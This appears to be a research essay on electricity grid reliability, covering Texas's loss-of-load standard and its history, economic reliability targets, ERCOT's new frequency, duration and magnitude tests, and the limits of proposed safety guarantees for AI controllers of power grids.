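10 × 0.03277 + 355 × 0.00223 ≈ 1.12 days a year

The reserve margin is the same in both cases, 46%, but the data centre produces three times as many shortage days.

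Data centres could also make shortages rarer for everyone else. Senate Bill 6 requires new large customers to accept being cut off in an emergency, and ERCOT has been building a control-room tool to disconnect them, starting with sites located with a power plant. If operators can always cut off the 60 MW data centre before anyone else, the LOLE for the remaining customers returns to 0.053. Planners therefore have to decide whether cutting off a data centre counts as a shortage, and judge whether the disconnection will work in an emergency.

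## Is one day in ten years the right target, and can anyone check it?

The dispute over data centres in Texas concerns one input to the state's reliability assessment. ERCOT compares the result with a target, a loss-of-load expectation of 0.1, that has a weaker basis than its long use suggests. Engineers chose the target by judgement in the 1950s, and no grid stays the same long enough for its own record to show that it meets it.

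### How engineers settled on 0.1

Billinton and Chu, in *Early History on the Application of Probability Methods*, went through the early papers on generating reserves. They noted which papers proposed a target and whether the authors gave a reason for it. Four papers at a Chicago conference in 1947 started the subject, and all their authors thought that each system should choose its own level of reliability by judgement and local conditions. The figures in the papers of the next decade varied widely:

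| Year | Engineer | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Seelye | one shortage in 20, 30 or 50 years |
| 1947 | Loane and Watchorn | between one day in 27 years and one day in 88 |
| 1950 | Calabrese | one day in 50 years, after lowering the voltage |
| 1950 | Steinberg | one day in 7 years, as an example |
| 1950 | Watchorn | one day in 8 to 10 years |
| 1951 | Watchorn | one day in 10 years |
| 1951 | Stranrud | one day in 14.6 years, as an example |
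| 1958 | Halperin and Adler | one shortage in 5 years, without lowering the voltage |

Billinton and Chu conclude that C. W. Watchorn was probably the first to propose one day in ten years. In 1947, he and Loane implied that one day in 8.66 years would perhaps be undesirable, but three years later he had changed his mind and used the same figure in an example of a reasonable standard. He introduced the ten-year target with the words "it is believed" and gave no calculation.

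Part of the change may come from a difference in method. Watchorn's 1950 figure applied to studies that included errors in the load forecast, which raise the calculated LOLE. On the IEEE test grid, forecast errors with a standard deviation of 10% roughly tripled the LOLE. If the 1947 figures left these errors out, a grid with one shortage day in 27 years by the old method could have had one in about nine years by the new method. Billinton and Chu note that the same target requires more capacity when a study includes more sources of uncertainty, so a target of 0.1 may not represent the same level of reliability in different studies.

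By 1960 most papers used one day in ten years. That year a committee of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers compared three ways of measuring reliability, gave no target and wrote that choosing one required "informed judgement". Watchorn replied that 0.1 days a year was now generally accepted, but added that the possible savings might justify departing from it. Four years later he quoted the figure without qualification.

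Carden and colleagues found only one justification in the literature for the one-day-in-ten-years target, that customers were used to roughly this level of reliability. Stephen and colleagues call the criterion "arbitrary". Customers' apparent satisfaction is weak evidence for the target, because they can hardly notice whether a grid meets it. Carden and colleagues estimate that, on a typical system, one shortage in ten years leaves the average customer without power for about one minute a year, while faults on local lines do so for about 150 minutes.

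### Balancing the cost of capacity against the cost of outages

Economists would set the target by comparing what planners call the cost of new entry, which is the yearly cost of a megawatt of new capacity, with the value of lost load, which is the harm to customers from each megawatt-hour they want but don't get.

If a grid has H hours of shortage a year, one more megawatt supplies one more megawatt-hour in each of those hours. Its yearly benefit is therefore H times the value of lost load. Building pays as long as this exceeds the yearly cost, but each new plant also reduces H. Planners should stop when the two are equal:

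target hours per year = yearly cost of a megawatt of new capacity ÷ value of lost load

If, for illustration, a megawatt of new capacity costs £47,000 a year and a megawatt-hour of unserved demand is valued at £17,000, the target is 47,000 ÷ 17,000, or about 2.8 hours a year. Great Britain's standard is three hours a year. Stephen and colleagues note that in 2020 the European Union's energy regulators prescribed a standard in hours, based on the same two quantities.

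After ERCOT surveyed homes and businesses, the Public Utility Commission of Texas set the value of lost load for planning at $35,000 per megawatt-hour (ERCOT, 2026). If new capacity costs $100,000 per megawatt a year, a round figure for illustration, the right target would be 2.9 hours of shortage a year. In New York's 2025 study, the grid that met the one-day-in-ten-years standard had only 0.361 hours. At the same cost of capacity, 0.361 hours would be the right target if customers valued a lost megawatt-hour at about $277,000, eight times the Texas figure.

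The small grid of 100 MW units shows the same gap. A sixth unit cuts expected unserved energy from 102.4 to 8.4 MWh a year. At the Texas value of lost load, this saves customers $3.3 million a year, but the unit costs $10 million. The fifth unit pays for itself, because a four-unit grid would leave about 1,120 MWh a year unserved. By this reasoning, the owners should stop at five units and accept 0.64 shortage days a year, more than six times the target.

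The formula needs adjusting in practice. Because plants break down, a megawatt of capacity avoids slightly less than a megawatt of shortage. Plants also earn money by selling power in ordinary hours, and planners who subtract these earnings from a plant's cost get a stricter target.

The value of lost load is much harder to estimate. If operators in February 2021 shed an average of half the 20,000 MW maximum over 70 hours, Texans lost about 700,000 MWh. The Dallas Fed analysts' estimate of $4.3 billion for that electricity then works out to roughly $6,000 per megawatt-hour. With that value and the same $100,000 for capacity, the target would be about 16 hours a year instead of 2.9.

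Both values are averages, but the harm from an outage depends heavily on who loses power and for how long. A family without heating for a third day suffers far more per megawatt-hour than one that waits an hour for the lights to come back. A single value for every hour therefore understates the harm of long shortages, and it's unclear how that value should account for deaths.

### Why planners might still prefer the stricter target

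On the system that Carden and colleagues studied, reading the one-day-in-ten-years rule as one shortage event in ten years required a reserve margin 4.5 percentage points higher than reading it as 2.4 hours of shortage a year. The higher margin reduces the average customer's time without power by about six minutes a year.

At $100,000 per megawatt, the additional 1,620 MW costs about $162 million a year. The two readings differ by about 2.1 hours of shortage a year. If operators cut 5% of load in a shortage, as Carden and colleagues assume when they calculate the minutes, the stricter reading avoids about 3,800 MWh of outages a year, worth $132 million at the Texas value. They also report that shortfalls on large systems average nearer 1% of load, which would reduce the saving to $26 million. Counting only avoided outages, the stricter reading is not quite worth its cost at 5% and clearly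 not worth it at 1%.

Carden and colleagues base their argument for larger margins mainly on prices. When supply is tight, utilities buy emergency power at very high prices, and customers pay for it even if nobody loses power. They cite California's energy crisis of 2000–01 as an example. Spare capacity makes such years rarer, so it works partly as insurance. They write that these benefits can be worth billions of dollars, but warn that the target of one day in ten years can produce a margin that is too high or too low, depending on the system.

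The Canadian utility Ontario Hydro reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Its planners used surveys of what outages cost customers to estimate total system cost, including the cost of outages, at reserve margins from 18% to 38%. The total changed little over a range of margins around the lowest-cost one. They chose the more reliable end of that range because costs rose faster with too little reserve than with too much, and because the model left out some risks.

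This is a good reason to build slightly more capacity than the formula gives, but a few points of extra margin protect a grid only against small errors in the model. ERCOT's extreme forecast for the winter of 2020–21 was 67,208 MW, so another 4.5 points of margin would have added about 3,000 MW. Operators had to shed up to 20,000 MW, and some of the extra plants would have frozen too.

### What a clean record can prove

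A grid operator might point to ten years without a shortage as evidence that the grid meets the standard. If shortages arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of having none in a given period is

chance of no shortage = e^(−rate × years)

| True rate per year | No shortage in 10 years | No shortage in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 82% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.005% | practically 0 |

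A decade without a shortage is good evidence that a grid doesn't average one shortage a year, but weak evidence against an average of 0.3 a year, three times the target, because one in twenty grids with that rate would also go a decade without a shortage. To rule out every rate above 0.1 a year with 95% confidence, an operator needs about 30 years without a shortage, since e^(−0.1 × 30) is 5%. If there is one shortage during the record, the operator needs 47 years in total, and if there are two, 63 years.

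The test would also fail many good grids. A grid that exactly meets the standard has only a 5% chance of 30 clean years, and even one five times safer would fail nearly half the time.

Failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. ERCOT has shed load across its grid in two events since the start of 2011, in February 2011 and February 2021. At the standard's rate of 0.1 events a year, the chance of two or more in 16 years is about 47%. At 0.3 a year, the chance of two or fewer is about 14%. The record is therefore compatible with a grid that meets the standard and with one that has three times as many shortages as the standard allows. Starting the count in a year with a shortage also makes the grid look somewhat worse than a random starting date would.

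The calculation also assumes that the grid stays the same for 30 years. Life:Powered (2026) reports in *How to Solve ERCOT's Winter Reliability Problem* that Texas has added more than 30 GW of solar power, 20 GW of batteries and 10 GW of wind since the 2021 storm, compared with 4 GW of gas. The grid therefore kept changing and growing during the clean years from 2022 to 2026.

Pooling the records of many grids would provide more data. If each of the 23 areas in NERC's long-term assessment had 0.1 shortages a year, together they would have about 23 in a decade, enough to show whether the average rate was far from the target. But a single storm can strike several areas, so their records are not fully independent. The average could also be good even if one grid were very unsafe.

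### Near misses, stress tests and outside review

Since planners can't wait 30 years, they test the model behind the number in other ways. For example, in a backcast they run the model on past weather and compare its results with what happened. The outage model of Murphy and colleagues did much better than the standard method in a backcast, but it underestimated the outages in the 2014 polar vortex. Most of the days in a backcast are ordinary, so a good result is weak evidence that the model is accurate in extreme cold.

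Near misses happen more often than outages, so they provide more data, and operators can learn from them without anyone losing power. Suppose a model predicts one energy emergency a year and one load shed every ten years. The grid should then have about ten emergencies in a decade. If it has 20, the model is almost certainly too optimistic, since the chance of at least 20 when the true average is ten is about 0.3%.

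After the storms of early 2026, FERC and NERC found no significant disruptions, according to T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements During Winter 2026* (2026). They credited better preparation, the new cold-weather standards, and emergency orders from the US Secretary of Energy that made more plants available. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge". How much credit the planning deserves depends on what would have happened without the orders.

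A stress test calculates what one severe event would do to the grid. Life:Powered, a group that campaigns for more gas, coal and nuclear power, ran one for Texas in 2030 with a winter storm that it expects once in ten years. It found over 40 hours of outages and a shortage of up to 18 GW. The result depends on the group's assumptions about which plants companies will build, and its policy position gives it a motive to make those assumptions pessimistic. But anyone can dispute them one by one, which is harder with a single LOLE figure.

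The weak point of a stress test is the choice of event. ERCOT's scenarios for the winter of 2020–21 were also a stress test, and actual load and outages both far exceeded their worst case.

Outside reviewers can catch some of these mistakes. Consultants from E3 suggested changes to PJM's model, and New York publishes how much each change to its model raises or lowers the required margin. Where data are scarce, planners can ask experts. Bell et al. (2020), in *Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement*, used a workshop to estimate the probability of a major power failure. Such methods often test the experts first on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who did well. This makes their judgement easier to inspect, but experts who have lived through the same mild decades may overlook the same risks.

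### How Texas limits the length and size of shortages

After February 2021, Texas lawmakers ordered a reliability standard in Senate Bill 3, and the commission adopted one in September 2024. ERCOT uses more than one criterion because LOLE is an average and doesn't isolate extreme events such as a multi-day winter storm.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas requires a simulated grid to pass three tests:

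- **Frequency:** at most one loss-of-load event in ten years on average.
- **Duration:** no event of 12 hours or more, except in up to 1% of simulations.
- **Magnitude:** no hour in which the average load shed reaches the amount that operators can safely rotate, except in up to 1% of simulations.

ERCOT must recalculate the magnitude limit each year. It proposed 13,988 MW for 2026, along with a scaled value for 2029 (ERCOT, 2026).

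The percentages are the shares of simulations that may exceed each limit. If each simulation covers one year, the rule allows a shortage of 12 hours or more about once in a century. Since the frequency test allows about one event in ten years, roughly one event in ten can be that long. ERCOT's public summary of the rule omits the percentages and gives 12 hours as the maximum across all simulated outcomes, but in a study of 5,000 simulated years, the rule would allow about 50 with a longer shortage.

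The draft rule, the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Proposal for Publication of New 16 TAC §25.508* (2024), let load shed exceed the magnitude limit in only 0.25% of simulations, or one year in 400. The final rule allows one in 100. It also measures load shed as an hourly average instead of an instantaneous peak, which makes the limit easier to meet. The final rule is stricter in other ways. It counts a shortage as soon as operators must shed load to protect their minimum reserves, and it requires ERCOT to repeat the assessment at least every three years instead of every five.

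The draft also limited the frequency of shortages to 0.1 days a year, but the final text limits it to one event in ten years, so a shortage lasting several days now counts once.

### February 2021 under the new rule

Operators shed load for more than 70 hours in February 2021, about six times the duration limit. At the worst point they shed 20,000 MW, 43% more than the proposed magnitude limit for 2026. The limit for the smaller grid of 2021 would probably have been lower.

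One storm can't break the rule by itself, because the rule applies to a simulated grid and allows for rare disasters. What matters is how often the grid would fail this badly. Cold spells comparable to that of 2021 have struck Texas about once every 18 years. If each one caused a similar shortage on the grid of early 2021, the simulation would show 0.056 such events a year:

| Test | Grid of early 2021, cold spells alone | Limit |
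|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.056 events a year | 0.1 |
| Duration of 12 hours or more | 5.6% of years | 1% |
| Load shed too large to rotate | 5.6% of years | 1% |

If other causes added few shortages, that grid could have passed the frequency test while exceeding the other two limits more than fivefold. The commission's additional tests would have revealed the problem, as long as the model included the correlated outages and the old cold spells.

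How planners weight old weather years can decide whether a grid meets the standard. In a model with 40 equally weighted weather years, each year accounts for 2.5% of the simulations. If the weather of 1989 causes a shortage of more than 12 hours in every simulation that uses it, that year alone makes the grid fail the duration test. If planners give recent years more weight and the share for 1989 falls below 1%, the same grid passes. In a trial assessment, ERCOT (2026) found that weighting recent years more heavily reduced the overall LOLE. This weighting is reasonable because Texas has warmed, but it lowers the calculated risk without making any plant less likely to freeze.

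In Life:Powered's stress test, a once-in-ten-years storm causes outages of over 40 hours, so outages that long would occur in about 10% of years, ten times the tolerance. The test's 18 GW shortage is also well above the 2026 limit. If the group's assumptions are right, Texas would clearly exceed the limits in 2030.

### The first Texas assessment

ERCOT had to begin its first assessment in 2026, covering that year and 2029. It ran a trial beforehand, which Kevin Carden of the consultancy PowerGem presented to ERCOT's working group on 23 January (ERCOT, *SAWG Meeting*, 2026). PowerGem estimated that the 2026 grid needed 15 GW of perfect capacity, meaning capacity that never fails, to pass all three tests.

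The estimated shortfall is about a sixth of the summer's record load. Covering it with real plants would take more capacity, for example nearly 25 GW of gas turbines at the 61% rating PJM gives turbines without a second fuel. The estimate is provisional because it comes from a practice run for the official study, and it also depends on the demand forecast. ERCOT expected the 2026 peak to fall between 90.5 and 98 GW, a range half as wide as the shortfall.

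The economic formula gives a rough idea of whether closing such a gap would be worthwhile. At $100,000 per megawatt, 15 GW would cost $1.5 billion a year. At the Texas value of lost load, $35,000 per MWh, it would have to prevent about 43,000 MWh of unserved energy in an average year to break even. A shortage like the one in 2021, roughly 700,000 MWh, would average about 39,000 MWh a year if it happened once every 18 years. Assuming $35,000 is about right, the new capacity would nearly pay for itself if it prevented all of that loss and the grid were still as exposed to cold as it was in 2021. Plants are now better prepared, so the true saving is probably smaller.

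ERCOT has apparently published no official results, and it expected the late load forecast to delay the study. ERCOT has also been updating its estimate of the cost of new capacity, which most commenters on its assumptions had supported. Its consultants recommended a large gas turbine as the reference plant, and their estimate will assume that the turbine market returns to normal. If turbines stay expensive, the plants Texas needs will cost more than the study suggests.

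If the grid fails the assessment, the independent market monitor must review ERCOT's proposed market changes and their costs. The rule doesn't ask the monitor to review the simulation. Outsiders can object to the modelling assumptions during a comment period of at least 30 days, and again once ERCOT files the results.

### Limits on unserved energy

Other organisations are moving towards limits on expected unserved energy, which reflects both the size and the length of a shortage. The Texas rule requires ERCOT to report this figure but sets no limit on it.

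*Evolving planning criteria for a sustainable power grid* (2026) calls planning by one day in ten years "insufficient" for a grid with more variable supply and growing demand. It describes NERC's recommended thresholds for unserved energy as a share of yearly demand, where a share near zero is low risk, up to 0.002% is medium risk, and anything higher is high risk. Henry reports that NERC's 2025 assessment of 23 areas compared probabilistic measures with defined thresholds. Measuring unserved energy as a share of demand also makes it easier to compare grids of different sizes. Carden and colleagues found that a typical shortage cuts a larger share of load on a small system than on a large one, so customers of a small grid can lose a larger share of their power even when both grids have the same LOLE.

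NERC's upper threshold, 0.002% of annual energy demand, is much looser than one day in ten years in some cases. The two versions of the IEEE test grid with an LOLE of 0.1, which is one day in ten years, would lose about 0.0001% and 0.00015% of their energy, 13 to 20 times less than the threshold. Texas's demand was around 400 million MWh a year at the time of the 2021 storm, so the threshold would allow a shortage of about 8,000 MWh a year. The 2021 shortage equaled nearly 90 years of that allowance, and one such storm every 18 years would put Texas at about five times the threshold on average.

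Other places still count shortages, but in a different way. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which plans for the north-western United States, uses the probability that a year has any shortage. PJM rates plants by unserved energy but still sets its reserve margin by the standard of one day in ten years.

Expected unserved energy is also an average. A grid that loses 100 MWh every year has the same expected value as one that loses 10,000 MWh once a century, although the second loss could be a disaster. ESIG's *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (2024) lists conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes, among its terms. For the worst 1% of years, it would be 100 MWh on the first grid and 10,000 MWh on the second.

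These measures describe the harm to customers better than a count of days does, but they are harder to check because a few extreme events can account for most of the expected loss. If Texas had a shortage like the one in 2021 every 18 years on average, and no others, it would have a 57% chance of getting through a given decade with no shortages.

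## What do proposals for AI control of the grid guarantee?

A loss-of-load expectation holds only relative to a model of the grid, and the guarantees proposed for AI control of the grid have the same limit. So far, researchers can prove how badly certain neural networks could violate voltage or line limits on test grids of up to 793 nodes. They can also block actions that a simulator predicts will overload a line, and give a range for future load that is reliable as long as the future resembles the past. Nobody has proved anything comparable for a whole grid run by AI.

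### What AI does now

Forecasting is the grid task where machine learning is most established. New York's operator uses neural networks in its load forecasts, and Obst and colleagues describe a statistical learning model as EDF's lead forecasting tool.

Researchers have tested AI for relieving grid congestion mostly in simulators. A line is congested when the power flowing through it would exceed what it can safely carry. Operators can relieve congestion by switching lines, moving output from one power plant to another, curtailing wind and solar farms, or using batteries. The number of options grows quickly when operators combine actions. A grid with 59 lines has 59 ways to disconnect one line and 1,711 ways to disconnect two.

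The French grid operator RTE and its partners turned this problem into a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, in which software runs a simulated grid. Entrants used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and hybrid methods, according to *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026). The best methods combine learning with other techniques. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes an agent derived from a winning 2023 entry that combines switching, continuous control and operators' rules of thumb.

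Other proposals are further from use. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) describes a learned controller that adjusts how easily power flows through each line after a fault. The controller reduced frequency fluctuations by 53% on average in a simplified model of the UK grid, but nobody has fully validated it with existing dispatch systems.

A central computer can't easily calculate and send instructions to millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. The University of Oxford paper *SAGEflex* says industry hasn't adopted AI to coordinate these devices because such AI lacks safety guarantees.

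Some researchers also want language models to help operators with planning and diagnosis. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends that conventional software do the calculations and that a "verification gate" check every result against physical limits before an operator sees it. Without these safeguards, language models tend to produce plausible numbers that no real grid could achieve.

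### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in safety-critical AI, because testers may miss rare failures and conditions change after the tests. They propose that such systems carry a quantitative guarantee with three parts:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
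- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Their examples include self-driving cars and data-centre management but no grid task, so here is a simple one. Two 100 MW lines supply a town that also has a 50 MW battery. An AI system chooses the battery's output for the next hour.

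In the world model, if one line fails, the other carries the town's load minus the battery's output, with losses ignored. The model also assumes that the load will stay between 120 and 140 MW, that at most one line will fail, and that the battery has enough charge. The specification is that no line carries more than 100 MW during the hour, even after a failure.

The verifier checks the worst case. If the AI system proposes 30 MW from the battery, the remaining line might have to carry 140 − 30 = 110 MW, so the verifier rejects the proposal. At 40 MW, the flow can't exceed 100 MW for any load in the range, so the verifier accepts it.

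This proof is correct, but it doesn't protect the line if the load reaches 150 MW. If planners widened the range to 100 to 160 MW to be safe, the battery would have to supply 60 MW, which it can't, so the verifier would reject every proposal.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from no model, through simulators learned from data, to models proven to follow from the laws of physics. A system can use higher-ranked models for its engineering and lower-ranked ones for social behaviour. In the example, the flow equation could rank near the top, but the load range could not, because it depends on what people in the town do. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possibilities without probabilities and requiring the verifier to check them all. The load range of 120 to 140 MW is such a set.

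They also show how model errors add up. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For hourly decisions with ε = 0.1%, this gives a 97.6% chance of no wrong decisions over a day but only a 0.016% chance over a year. To reach 90% over a year, ε must be about 0.0012%, or one wrong hour in roughly nine and a half years. An operator would need decades of records to confirm an error rate that low.

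One objection to the framework is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but an operator can't use it to work out how large ε is.

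Partly for this reason, they recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and having a backup controller ready. Grid operators already do something similar. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that operators run the grid under fixed rules for balance, line flows and voltage, with alarms and automatic protection. In the example, a monitor could raise the battery's output as soon as the load passed 138 MW.

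### ARIA's programme and its grid project

The Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, is spending £59 million on a programme that Dalrymple started, based on these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists grid balancing among the fields where it might demonstrate the results, along with secure software, supply chains and clinical trials.

SAGEflex, one of the programme's grid projects, ran at the University of Oxford from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026 under Thomas Morstyn, a power systems researcher, and Jakob Foerster, a reinforcement learning researcher. It studied multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn at once, for devices such as cars, heat pumps and batteries. Oxford lists three aims: a graded set of test problems, a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and an extension of the platform to ARIA's "gatekeeper"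 approach, in which a verifier must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Oxford's descriptions of the project include no results.

ARIA has since moved away from physical systems. It cancelled a planned second round of funding for such applications, although the first-round projects could run to their scheduled end and a few might get extensions. In May 2026 it updated the programme's plan to focus on verification tools and cybersecurity, and it is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. It said that AI capabilities had advanced faster than it projected, and that it had been wrong to think developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market.

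Grid balancing is still listed as a possible demonstration. The new projects could also help grids indirectly, since Dalrymple and colleagues consider protecting power grids from cyberattacks one of the most important uses of their approach.

### Proving limits for a neural network

Grid operators regularly solve a problem called optimal power flow, in which they find the cheapest combination of generator outputs that serves the load and keeps lines and voltages within their limits. Exact solutions take a lot of computing, so researchers train neural networks to imitate them. A network can be thousands of times faster, but its solution might violate a limit under a combination of loads that nobody tested.

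In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) calculated how bad such a violation could be on four test grids. The grids have 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Their proofs cover every combination of loads in which each load is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

A neural network is a chain of sums and simple nonlinear steps, often max(0, z). The verifier encloses each nonlinear step between straight lines, which it can carry through the rest of the network. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1) ÷ 2. The result is a bound on each output that holds for every load in the range.

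These bounds can be loose. At z = 0 the true value is 0, but the straight-line upper bound is 0.5. The verifier can remove this error by treating negative and positive z separately, but the number of cases can double with each split. Giraud and colleagues stopped the search after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones.

Adding the proved worst case to the network's training penalty lowered the bound on voltage violations on the 793-bus grid from 53 times normal voltage to 0.35 times. The table shows the results for networks that predict the voltage at every bus.

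| Buses | Worst voltage violation in 5,000 tests | Proved bound on voltage violation | Proved bound on line violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 793 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 2.12 |

Voltages are fractions of normal voltage, and line violations are in units of squared current. The paper reports that it verified all operating limits, by which it means that it proved a bound on the size of violations, so some may still occur. The proof ruled out overloaded lines only on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, the worst voltage violation is between 0.05, which occurred in a test, and 0.35, the proved upper bound. Operators normally keep voltage within about 5 to 10% of its normal value, so a deviation 35% beyond that range would be a serious failure. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may have to shrink before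 widespread use.

Real line flows could also differ from the ones in the proof. The verifier calculates line flows from voltages that the neural network predicts, but the power implied by those voltages doesn't exactly match customer demand. On the 793-bus grid, the average mismatch at individual buses was about 15%.

A second design avoids this problem but allows weaker proofs. It predicts only the generators' settings and passes them to a conventional solver, which matches the load exactly. The verifier can't trace its bounds through the solver, so it can prove limits for the generators but not for the lines. This design is also only 40 to 140 times faster than solving the full problem, while the first design is at least 6,780 times faster.

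Neither proof covers loads above 100% of nominal, the ones operators worry about most in a heat wave or a freeze. The calculations also use one fixed layout of lines, so they don't apply once a line has failed.

### Checking each action before it happens

Engineers can check each action a neural network proposes, rather than prove something about the network in advance. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a filter that simulates the grid one step ahead for each action a learned policy proposes. If any line would exceed its limit, the filter blocks the action and the controller does nothing.

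In 20 test runs on a small grid, Malik disconnected a line and measured how long each controller kept the grid running, up to 200 steps. A line is at its limit when its loading is 1.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

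The filter helped, but lines still exceeded their limits with the simpler policy. These results contradict Malik's claim that the filter enforces safety whatever the quality of the policy. The controller could only disconnect a line or do nothing. When an outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded, so blocking bad actions isn't enough to keep lines within their limits.

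The filter also leaves out the random disturbances in the paper's model of the grid, such as changes in load and line failures. Its prediction uses only the current state and the proposed action, so the filter can't protect against an outage in the next step.

A real guarantee would require a set of safe states and a proof that, in each of them, at least one available action keeps the grid inside the set, whatever disturbance on a stated list occurs. Malik offers no such proof. All the tests were in a simulator, and on a larger grid the learned policy survived all 200 steps without the filter, so that test provides little evidence about the filter's value. The paper also describes the larger grid inconsistently, giving it 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another, although connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines.

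Guarantees are easier to make for a single device. Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, train controllers for soft open points, which are electronic devices that move power between neighbouring local networks. A final step, based on physics and not learned, adjusts every action to fit the device's limits. Suppose a device can carry 1 unit of total power and the controller selects 0.9 of active power and 0.8 of reactive power (the kind that supports voltage). The total is √(0.9² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.2, so dividing both by this total brings the action within the limit. This keeps the device within its limits for any load, but the wider network's voltages still depend on what the controller has learned.

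*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) offers a statistical check that works with any controller. Fully simulating whether the loss of any single line or plant would overload another line takes time, so the method uses a quick approximation to decide which cases to skip, and fully simulates some of those anyway as an audit.

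An audit can support a guarantee because it samples the skipped cases at random. If more than 1% of those cases were dangerous, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be below 5%. This holds however much the grid has changed since last year, because the sample comes from current cases. The paper tested its method with a conventional controller and left testing with a trained AI controller to future work. It presents the method as a supplement to full checks where rules require them.

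### Putting a range around the load forecast

Conformal prediction can turn any load forecast into a range with a stated probability, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. For example, a forecaster can take 99 past days not used to fit the model and rank the forecast errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 600 MW, tomorrow's range is the forecast plus or minus 600 MW.

Tomorrow's error will be the 100th. If it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and then the load falls within the range. In general, with m past errors and a target probability of 1 − α, the forecaster uses the error at place

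k = (m + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee holds even for a poor forecasting model, though the range will be wider. It requires past and future errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Tomorrow must therefore not differ systematically from the days in the record.

Electricity demand data isn't exchangeable. A heat wave causes several large forecast errors in a row, new data centres push the load up, and during the 2020 lockdowns weekday demand began to resemble Saturday demand. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) notes that time series data generally isn't exchangeable. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) tests its methods on Australian electricity data from the 1990s, first in the original order and then after a random shuffle, which makes the data exchangeable. Only the first test resembles the task of grid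 operators, who must forecast future demand from past data.

Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) relax the condition somewhat in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* by allowing each day to depend on earlier ones. Their tests include New York's day-ahead load errors. They prove that coverage, the share of days on which the load falls within the range, approaches the target as the data grow. The gap between coverage and the target comes partly from errors in the fitted model and partly from the limited number of calibration days, m. If the influence of past days fades quickly, the second part shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/3), so eight times as many days halve the bound on it. But the theory assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical pattern stays the same over time, so it doesn't cover a lockdown or a boom in data centres.

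A sudden change in demand can sharply reduce coverage. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5%, so the 90% range is ±2.5%. If a lockdown then makes forecasts 5% too high on average, only about 5% of loads fall within the range.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) follows eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in early 2020. Coverage fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard tests detected a change in all eight, but their results were almost unrelated to how much coverage fell. The tasks don't involve electricity, but the results suggest that a grid operator shouldn't assume that a small detected change means a small loss of coverage.

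Forecasters can correct the forecast range if they know what kind of change occurred. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to past cases resembling the future. If hot days were 10% of the record and will be 30% of next summer, each past hot day counts three times. This works only if people use the same amount of power at a given temperature as before, so it would correct for a hotter summer but not for a lockdown.

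Another approach adjusts the range after each day's result. With a 90% target, it widens the range after each miss and narrows it by a ninth as much after each success, so the adjustments balance when one day in ten is a miss. The long-run success rate then stays near 90% even if the pattern changes, but the forecaster could miss several days in a row right after the change.

An average of 90% also allows about 36 misses a year, and they could all fall on the hottest and coldest days. A stricter target needs much more data. To limit misses to one day in ten years, the formula needs at least 3,649 calibration days, which is ten years of days that all resemble the future.

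### Limits of physics and limits of people

The equations for line flows and voltages don't depend on a load forecast, so engineers can prove that a line is safe for every load in a range. The probability that the load stays in that range depends on how people use electricity. In the example of the town, the verifier's arithmetic is certain, but a range of 120 to 140 MW from conformal prediction would be reliable only if the next hour resembles the past.

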